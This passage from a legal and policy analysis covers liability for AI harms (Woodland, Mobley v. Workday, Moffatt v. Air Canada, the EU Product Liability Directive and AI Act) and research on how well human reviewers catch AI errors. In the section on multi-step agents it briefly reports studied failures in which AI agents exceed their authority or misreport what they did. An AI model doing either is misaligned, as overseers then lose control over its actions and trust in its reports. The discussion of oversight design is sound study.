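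*New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that the trust cannot avoid liability to the patient for a defect in a tool it bought. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies. But very few cases about AI harms have reached the English courts (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*), so whether the courts will agree remains open.

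### What if the supplier was careful too?

Suppose the supplier trained the tool on a large and varied set of scans, tested it against experienced radiologists and warned the trust about its known weaknesses, but the tool still describes an obvious tumour as a harmless scar. In *Woodland*, Lady Hale said the duty was to see that whoever performed it "did so without fault". Taken literally, this means the patient loses, because neither the trust nor the supplier was at fault. The Taskforce's example does not resolve the problem because, as Mills & Reeve describe it, the trust in that example points to the developer's fault.

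A court could instead judge the tool's reading itself. If an employed radiologist missed an obvious tumour, the trust would probably be liable, however good the radiologist's training and record. The trust owed the patient a careful diagnosis, and a reading that no competent radiologist would have given is arguably not careful. This approach would also stop a trust from reducing its liability by replacing radiologists with software.

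But it would extend *Woodland*, which concerned negligent people. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, wanted to stop nondelegable duties from "eating up the rule" that liability depends on fault. If a trust can breach its duty even when it and the tool's supplier were both careful, the duty comes close to a guarantee that the diagnosis will be right. A court could limit the extension to errors that would have been negligent if a radiologist had made them. If the tool missed a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed, the patient would then have no claim.

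### The trust's claim against the supplier

A trust that compensates the patient can seek a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 from anyone else who is liable to her for the same damage. The court sets a "just and equitable" contribution based on each party's responsibility, up to 100% of the compensation.

The trust can recover money from the supplier under the Act only if the supplier is also liable to the patient, usually because it was negligent or sold a defective product. If the supplier was careful and the law does not treat its software as a product, the trust recovers nothing under the Act. So a court that judged the tool's reading as if a doctor had made it could leave the trust to pay the whole amount, even though the trust had not been careless.

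The purchase contract may also limit the claim, because the Act does not override express terms that regulate or exclude contribution. Suppose the patient's damages are £600,000 and the court finds the supplier 80% responsible. The supplier's share would be £480,000. If the contract caps its total liability to the trust at £100,000, including for contribution, the trust has to bear £500,000:

£600,000 − £100,000 = £500,000

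The patient never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't prevent her from suing the supplier directly. The trust might also persuade a court that a cap in the supplier's standard terms is unreasonable and therefore unenforceable.

The supplier may have the same problem with the company whose AI model it built the tool on. A&O Shearman warns that the liability limits a developer negotiates with its customers may not match those in its contracts with providers. According to Legal IT Insider, the Taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. Companies in the middle could therefore be left with losses they cannot pass on to their customers or providers.

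### The American rules on contractors and programs

American courts often rely on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law. The Restatements of Torts begin with the rule that a hirer is not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, and then list exceptions. The second Restatement explained many of these exceptions as nondelegable duties. The third treats them as vicarious liability, because even a hirer who was careful must pay for the contractor's wrong.

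This description is clearer, but it makes the gap for AI more obvious. If the exceptions are forms of vicarious liability, the patient must show that a contractor committed a wrong, and a careful supplier has not committed one.

Hospitals' liability for contractors also varies by state. In *Jackson v. Power* (1987), the Alaska Supreme Court held that a hospital had a nondelegable duty to provide competent care in its emergency room, even though the doctor was an independent contractor. The state legislature later let hospitals avoid this liability if they met certain conditions, including telling patients that the doctor was a contractor. In many other states, liability depends on whether the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for the hospital. A patient who does not know that software read her scan would have even more reason to think the hospital had read it, but she would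 still have to show that someone was negligent.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) requires an agent to be a person, meaning a human or an entity that can hold rights and obligations. A comment describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and adds that a malfunction, even one nobody anticipated, has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other instrument. A hospital therefore cannot blame its diagnostic tool as if it were a separate wrongdoer. But hospitals are not automatically liable whenever an instrument fails, so the patient may still go uncompensated.

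### Should the law treat AI like an employee?

Several American and European scholars would close the gap by extending an employer's vicarious liability to AI. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior argues that AI is similar enough to a human agent that the people who use it should be strictly liable (liable without fault) for the harm it causes. Maarten Herbosch also discusses this extension in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025).

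Under the test in Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023), a company is an algorithm's employer if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. Both the trust and the supplier could meet this test for the diagnostic tool. The trust decides which scans the tool reads and saves radiologists' time by using it, while the supplier controls the updates and collects the fees.

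The main objection is that vicarious liability would still require the AI to have done something wrong, and no standard of reasonable care exists for a machine. An AI does not get tired or distracted, and it can make mistakes that no person would make.

One reply is that negligence law already judges people by their conduct, whatever they were thinking. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin build on this in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), arguing that a company should not be able to lower the standard of care it owes by using an AI agent instead of a human one. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott proposes comparing what a computer did with what a reasonable person would have done in its place.

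That comparison can be made in two ways. Suppose a hospital examines scans that contain 100 tumours, with these results:

| | Radiologists | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious tumours missed | 3 | 5 |
| Subtle tumours missed | 12 | 3 |
| Total missed | 15 | 8 |

If a court asked whether the tool is as accurate overall as a competent radiologist, it would find that it is, and none of the eight patients whose tumours the tool missed would be compensated. That includes five whose tumours any competent radiologist would have seen. If the court judged each reading separately, the hospital would pay those five. If the hospital had kept its radiologists, it would have paid only three patients, even though the radiologists would have missed seven more tumours than the tool. Under strict liability for every tumour the tool missed, the hospital would pay all eight patients.

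The rules that compensate more patients could therefore discourage a hospital from using a safer tool. Judging each reading separately still seems the best of these options. It gives the five patients the same rights they would have had against a human radiologist, and the cost of two extra claims would often be small compared with the savings from using the tool. Strict liability is easier to apply, but it would also compensate patients for subtle misses that are nobody's fault when a person makes them. No legislature or high court in England or the United States has adopted any of these proposals as a general rule.

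### Suing the supplier: Mobley v. Workday

Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability who applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the companies, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Federal employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. They also allow disparate impact claims, which challenge practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without adequate justification. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, which helps them when software, which has no intentions, made the selection.

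In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the main ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of hiring by letting its software recommend some applicants and reject others. Lin wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

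At this stage, Mobley only had to make plausible allegations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, those that persuaded Lin included the number of rejections and the fact that some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. These suggested, but did not prove, that no person had read his file.

Lin also explained that a supplier would not be an agent if the employer had not delegated any hiring work to it. For example, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the company that sold the spreadsheet would not be liable.

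The agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company with assets and legal obligations, so the ruling does not conflict with the Restatement's position that a program cannot be an agent. Chang's title and closing line blur the distinction between the company and its software by calling the algorithm itself the agent.

### When does a supplier become an agent?

Agents normally act under the control of the person who appoints them, but employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its scores. Chang replies that an employer has the right to control the work even if it rarely uses that right. It can switch features off, check the results, overrule individual rejections or cancel the contract. This fits the Restatement, but on its own this test would make many ordinary suppliers agents, because their customers have similar powers. Workday differs from the spreadsheet company because employers allegedly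 let its software decide which applicants moved forward.

The hardest cases involve software that only makes recommendations. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, even though a person formally makes every decision, but not if they treat its recommendation as one consideration among several.

Under this test, a supplier's liability depends on how carefully its customers' employees review its output. The supplier could benefit from discouraging automatic approval, for example by showing recruiters the reasons for a score. But its advertising may encourage automatic approval, and Chang suggests that applicants could use a supplier's claims about reduced screening time as evidence that recruiters approve its recommendations without much thought. The test would not apply to a company that only publishes a model for employers to run themselves,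 because the employers have not delegated anything to the company.

*Mobley* would be of limited help to the hospital patient because Lin was interpreting statutes that expressly cover agents, and the patient has no similar statute. Even if the diagnostic tool's supplier were the trust's agent, the patient would have to show that the supplier was negligent or sold a defective product.

Under the decision, employers remain liable for their own discriminatory hiring practices, and applicants can also sue the software supplier. Employers and suppliers can use indemnities to decide between themselves who bears the cost.

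California regulations that took effect in October 2025 use similar language. They define an agent to include anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even if an automated system does some or all of the work. Chang calls the agreement between Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers strong evidence that the theory is sound. But the three opinions are not independent, because the regulators finished after Lin's ruling and Mobley's lawyers had a strong incentive to use her wording. An appeals court could still reject the theory.

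### The Workday case in late 2026

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join his age claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Two months later, Lin included features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, even though Workday described HiredScore as a separate product. She considered what the software did in the hiring process rather than who had built it.

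Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. In June, Lin ruled that Workday might be liable under California law to applicants outside California, because it had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its headquarters in the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software used employment gaps as a sign of disability.

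In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. Workday relied on two federal appeals courts that had ruled against such claims, HR Dive reports. Those courts do not cover California, but if the appeals court for California agreed with them, applicants would lose the age claim even if Workday was an agent.

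Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias, and the applicants suing it asked for the test data. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the data. A company can therefore use its testing to reassure customers while withholding the results from people suing it. An employer that wants to rely on a supplier's tests should ask to see them before signing the contract.

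By November, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked Lin to break up this group and reject additional classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday argued that employers make the decisions, and that whether it acted as an agent would have to be judged job by job. It also said there was no evidence its AI had scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined.

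Workday pointed out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because most job applications fail, so applicants would report rejections from both groups even if the software made rejection more likely for some of them. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants succeeded with and without the features. The applicants' evidence also has a gap, because according to Workday their expert did not analyse age. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

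### Air Canada's chatbot

Mobley did not sue the employers that used Workday's software, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the defendant was the company that deployed the tool. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to a page linked from the chatbot's answer, the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

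British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. He received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

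Air Canada was liable for its own negligence because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal did not need to decide whether a chatbot can be negligent. The airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case offers little guidance on companies that have tested their chatbots thoroughly. The decision also does not bind other courts. Its most useful point for deployers is that they cannot expect customers to do their verification.

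### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The claimant still has to prove every part of the case. If the patient with the missed tumour sued a California hospital, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the diagnostic tool had acted on its own, but the law would let it dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. It could argue that it had chosen and monitored the tool carefully, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the supplier was more to blame. If both the hospital and the supplier were careful, the patient could lose a negligence claim.

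Defendants may also present the banned argument as one about foreseeability, saying they could not have foreseen an AI agent's action because the agent chose it without instructions. Courts could reasonably answer that people who deploy an AI agent know it will choose some of its own actions, so liability requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

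The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because the supplier can be liable even if it was careful. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

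An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missed tumour does not necessarily make a diagnostic tool defective, because nobody can expect it to find every one. A court will have to decide how good the tool should have been, possibly by comparing it with radiologists or with other tools. The supplier's precautions matter much less than in a negligence case, although the supplier may have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

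The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the supplier does not comply. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A supplier cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if an update under the supplier's control caused it. The supplier also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

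Hospitals and other deployers are generally outside the directive unless they substantially modify the product. Their liability still depends on national law.

The main limitation is the kind of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for business, or loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. They cannot claim for discrimination or financial loss alone. The patient with the missed tumour could therefore claim, but someone in Mobley's position could not, and neither could Moffatt or a shop that lost sales because its website crashed.

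The directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. Once Ireland has put the directive into its own law, a patient in Dublin injured by a newly marketed diagnostic tool could sue its supplier without proving carelessness. A patient in London injured by the same tool would first have to persuade a court that the software is a product.

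## Required human oversight in EU law, and how often reviewers catch errors

The Product Liability Directive helps patients after a defective tool has injured them. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is meant to prevent some of these injuries by having people oversee certain AI systems while they are in use. This works only if those people notice the system's errors, and in experiments doctors and business consultants often did not.

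### What the AI Act requires of suppliers and deployers

The oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI in a product such as a medical device is generally high-risk if one of those laws requires an outside body to assess the product. Workday's screening software would probably be in the first group if a European employer used it, and the hospital's diagnostic tool in the second. An agent that checks citations for a law firm would normally be in neither.

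The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier, which the Act calls the "provider", to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it when they should. The supplier can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

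The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the regulator and suspend the system's use.

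Neither article places a duty on the person doing the overseeing. A radiologist who accepts a wrong report without opening the scan may break her professional rules or her employment contract, but she does not break the AI Act. Her hospital may have broken it by giving her no training. Companies that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act gives injured patients no right to compensation, so they would need to claim under negligence or product liability law.

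The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The point about context seems right, because a supplier can warn that people rely too much on its tool, but the hospital decides whether a radiologist reads forty or four hundred scans in a shift. A patient's lawyer could argue that a reviewer without enough time lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. The hospital would reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources.

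### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes comparing faces captured on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, so an AI agent cannot be one of the two.

The word "separately" does much of the work. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly accept 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4% of them:

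0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If the second reviewer follows the first, as Poulton followed Cottee at Pinsent Masons, the figure stays at 20%. Even reviewers who work separately may be misled by the same blurred image, so the true figure would probably be between 4% and 20%.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border guards are among the most likely users of these systems, and a false match can lead them to detain the wrong person. Article 26 gives some protection by barring police who search recorded footage from making a decision that legally harms someone based solely on the system's output.

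### When these duties start

None of these duties applied in December 2026. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them a few days beforehand, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private employer could therefore keep using hiring software from 2027 for years without the oversight duties. However, suppliers often update AI products, and the amended Act does not say how large an update must be to count as significant.

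The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Suppliers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### The SCHUFA case and nominal human decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

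The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

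The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

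The result resembles Chang's test for Workday, under which a software supplier is the employer's agent if recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations. In both cases, the supplier may be held responsible for an output that someone else formally approved. But the Court did not examine what bank employees did with each application or set a percentage at which a score becomes decisive. It also left it to the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

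Suppose an insurer's AI agent checks claims for fraud, and staff reject 98 of every 100 that it flags. After SCHUFA, a court could well treat the flag itself as the decision. But careful reviewers would also agree with the agent 98% of the time if it were right that often, so the agreement rate alone doesn't prove that the staff are careless. To show that they reviewed the claims properly, the insurer would need other evidence, such as how long they spent on each file and how they handled the claims the agent wrongly flagged. European data protection authorities say in guidance that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review must be more than a token gesture.

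Article 22 may still change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal to stop framing the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then removed this change from a draft compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The article protects only people who are the subject of a decision, so it would not help a client whose lawyer filed an AI-written brief.

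### Professionals who received wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure how often people catch an AI's errors by planting the errors themselves. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI, then rated how suspicious the image looked, using a standard scale. The first ten supposed AI ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

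| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five radiologists, so its figure is imprecise.

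Training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole effect came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on them by about 28 points. These doctors probably had more training than many deployers will offer, and they surely knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Being "aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 puts it, does not seem to be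 enough.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found something similar among consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). The researchers designed one task, which required combining a company's sales figures with interview notes, so that GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the task right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it. On a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, however, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers.

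Current models would make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did. But these experiments measured how people handle plausible wrong answers, and a better model would not obviously help people handle them better. It could make people worse at catching errors, because rare errors are easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

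### Do delays and independent first answers help?

Reviewers may be less swayed by an AI's answer if they have to decide before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other methods on 199 people online in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants were asked to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. People still relied on some wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

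*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) concludes that an interruption helps only if it prompts real engagement instead of another habitual click. This is a fair warning for employers, since a reviewer with a long queue could type anything into the "your own answer" box to get to the next screen.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The two orders did not differ significantly, so deciding first had no clear benefit. However, the AI's diagnoses contained no planted errors, and deciding first should matter most when the AI is wrong.

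The doctors did much better with AI than without it. But the AI alone scored 90%, so the trial provides no evidence that adding a doctor improved on the AI. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI. Human review is therefore most useful where the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, such as what the patient said that morning.

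### Sixty-three seconds for each output

Most of the participants in these experiments had more time than a busy reviewer does. Suppose a company gives one person seven hours to review the 400 outputs that its AI agents produce each day:

7 × 3,600 ÷ 400 = 63 seconds

If a proper check takes ten minutes, one reviewer can check 42 of the 400 and will leave 358 unread. Checking all 400 properly would take nearly ten reviewers.

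The reviewer has to decide how to spend her seven hours. Suppose 2% of the outputs, or eight a day, contain an error. A proper check catches 80% of errors and a 63-second skim catches 20%.

| Approach | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 400 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Properly check 42 chosen at random | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Properly check the 42 riskiest, if they contain half the errors | 3.2 | 4.8 |
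| Hire enough people to check all 400 properly | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Skimming catches more than twice as many errors as checking 42 at random. It would come out ahead as long as a skim caught more than 8.4% of errors. But if her signature certified a proper check, she would be signing 400 false certificates a day. Checking the riskiest outputs is the best use of one person, but something has to pick them out, and if that is another AI, it may miss the same errors as the first. (A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the agents go wrong.)

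Managers have long had to judge how many staff one person can supervise. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call this the "span of control" and argue that organisations need to know how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The AI Act does not require deployers to work this out, but it is hard to see how they could provide meaningful oversight without doing so.

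### When is a check worth the reviewer's effort?

Reviewers may skip checks even when they have the time and no automation bias. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. In a simplified version with a check of fixed length, checking is worth her while if:

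(1 − *a*) × *c* × (*w* × *V* − *R*) > *K*

Here *a* is the chance that the AI's output is right, *c* is the chance that she catches an error, and *w* is the chance that her own second attempt is right. *V* is how much better off she is if the final result is right instead of wrong. *R* is the cost of redoing the task, and *K* is the cost of the check.

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, and redoing the task takes 20 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time. A correct result is worth an hour of effort to the reviewer, who might otherwise get a complaint. It is worth 50 hours to the company, which might otherwise be sued. The expected benefit of one check to the reviewer, in minutes, is:

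0.05 × 0.8 × (0.95 × 60 − 20) ≈ 1.5

| | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of one check to the reviewer | 1.5 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Benefit of one check to the company | 113 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Cost of the check | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The company wants her to check in both cases, but she has no selfish reason to, so by the model's standards she is not being irrational or lazy if she skips the checks. If the law does not let injured patients sue the company, a correct result is worth less to it, and it may stop wanting the checks too.

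In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who is slightly worse than another at spotting errors may do no checking at all, while the other checks thoroughly. A better AI can also lower the quality of some people's work, because they stop doing tasks themselves before they are good enough at checking to make up for its mistakes. The remedies in the model include raising the worker's own stake in a correct result and rewarding checks that the employer can observe, though both can affect workers unevenly. The employer would also have to observe real checking, because rewarding the time a file stays open would mostly encourage workers to leave files open.

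Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays, which took about a third less time with the AI. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 45% of cases when working alone and in 39% when using the AI. The AI alone matched them in 37%. From these figures, Huang and colleagues estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But 39% and 37% of 38 cases are 15 and 14 cases, so the estimate depends on a difference of one case and can't be generalized to other clinicians.

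In the model, a reviewer also never changes a right answer to a wrong one, but real reviewers do. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a reviewer wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs, she adds more errors than she could remove.

### Reviewing agents that take many steps

So far the reviewer has had one finished output to check, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it produces one, and some of them can't be undone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at monthly patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence long after it happened.

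Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent set limits in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, then review what it did and adjust the limits. This is close to the flow charts that the SRA accepted in *Mazur*. Baum and colleagues think Article 14 can accommodate this kind of oversight. They also argue that the person who set the limits should be morally responsible for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is an ethical claim, and courts have not adopted it as a rule of liability.

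The limits should depend on the task. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how easily people can check and reverse the results. An agent that drafts an email needs less control than one that sends it. Shi and DiFranzo similarly propose focusing human attention just before consequential steps such as payments, because people who are constantly asked for approval get tired and consent without much thought.

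Buyers may struggle to find out whether an agent works this way. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and similar sources about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent used tools, and 37 described records of its actions. Only six clearly described where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only four made clear whether the checker was independent of it. Companies may have controls they don't publish, so these counts measure what the sources disclose, not how safe the agents are.

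In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users judged descriptions of failures, such as an AI agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. They rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than users who had not. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of who catches which failures, but they suggest that reviewers might benefit more from practising on real failures than from a general warning about automation bias.

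### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

If reviewers often miss errors, requiring a reviewer may do more to settle who gets the blame than to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Datoo expresses much the same worry by comparing lawyers to fuses.

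The standard example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US crash investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving. It had also recently cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

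Vasquez was looking down and did not brake in time. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, she had been streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

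Htin sees this as a human absorbing the blame for a failure of design. That is too generous to Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor a system that nearly always works. Uber could foresee that some operators would stop watching, and unlike Vasquez, it could have put a second person in the car or left the emergency braking on.

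Htin goes further, arguing that a law requiring oversight that people cannot reliably provide in effect requires them to breach their duty. The argument does not quite fit the AI Act, because Articles 14 and 26 place the duties on companies. It better fits a signature rule for an employee who has 63 seconds per document.

### Should the law require human oversight at all?

Ben Green made the broadest case against these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people could not do what the policies expected of them. He also found that the promise of oversight made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because they could point to a human safeguard that didn't work.

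Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before using one. The public could then review and reject the plan. The draft Annex 22 for drug makers takes a small step in this direction, since it would require companies to monitor their reviewers' performance. The AI Act does not require a deployer to test its reviewers before relying on them.

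One reply to Green is that a named reviewer is useful even if she misses many errors, because she has a reason to demand better checks. The threat of personal sanctions changes behaviour. After the ruling in *Lexos*, lawyers who sign other people's briefs have good reason to ask who looked up the citations, and finance chiefs responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by collecting certificates from their subordinates. Huang and colleagues' model also partly supports the reply. With the figures above and an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer would start checking once a correct result was worth about five hours of effort to her instead of one. A credible risk of discipline could easily raise the value that much.

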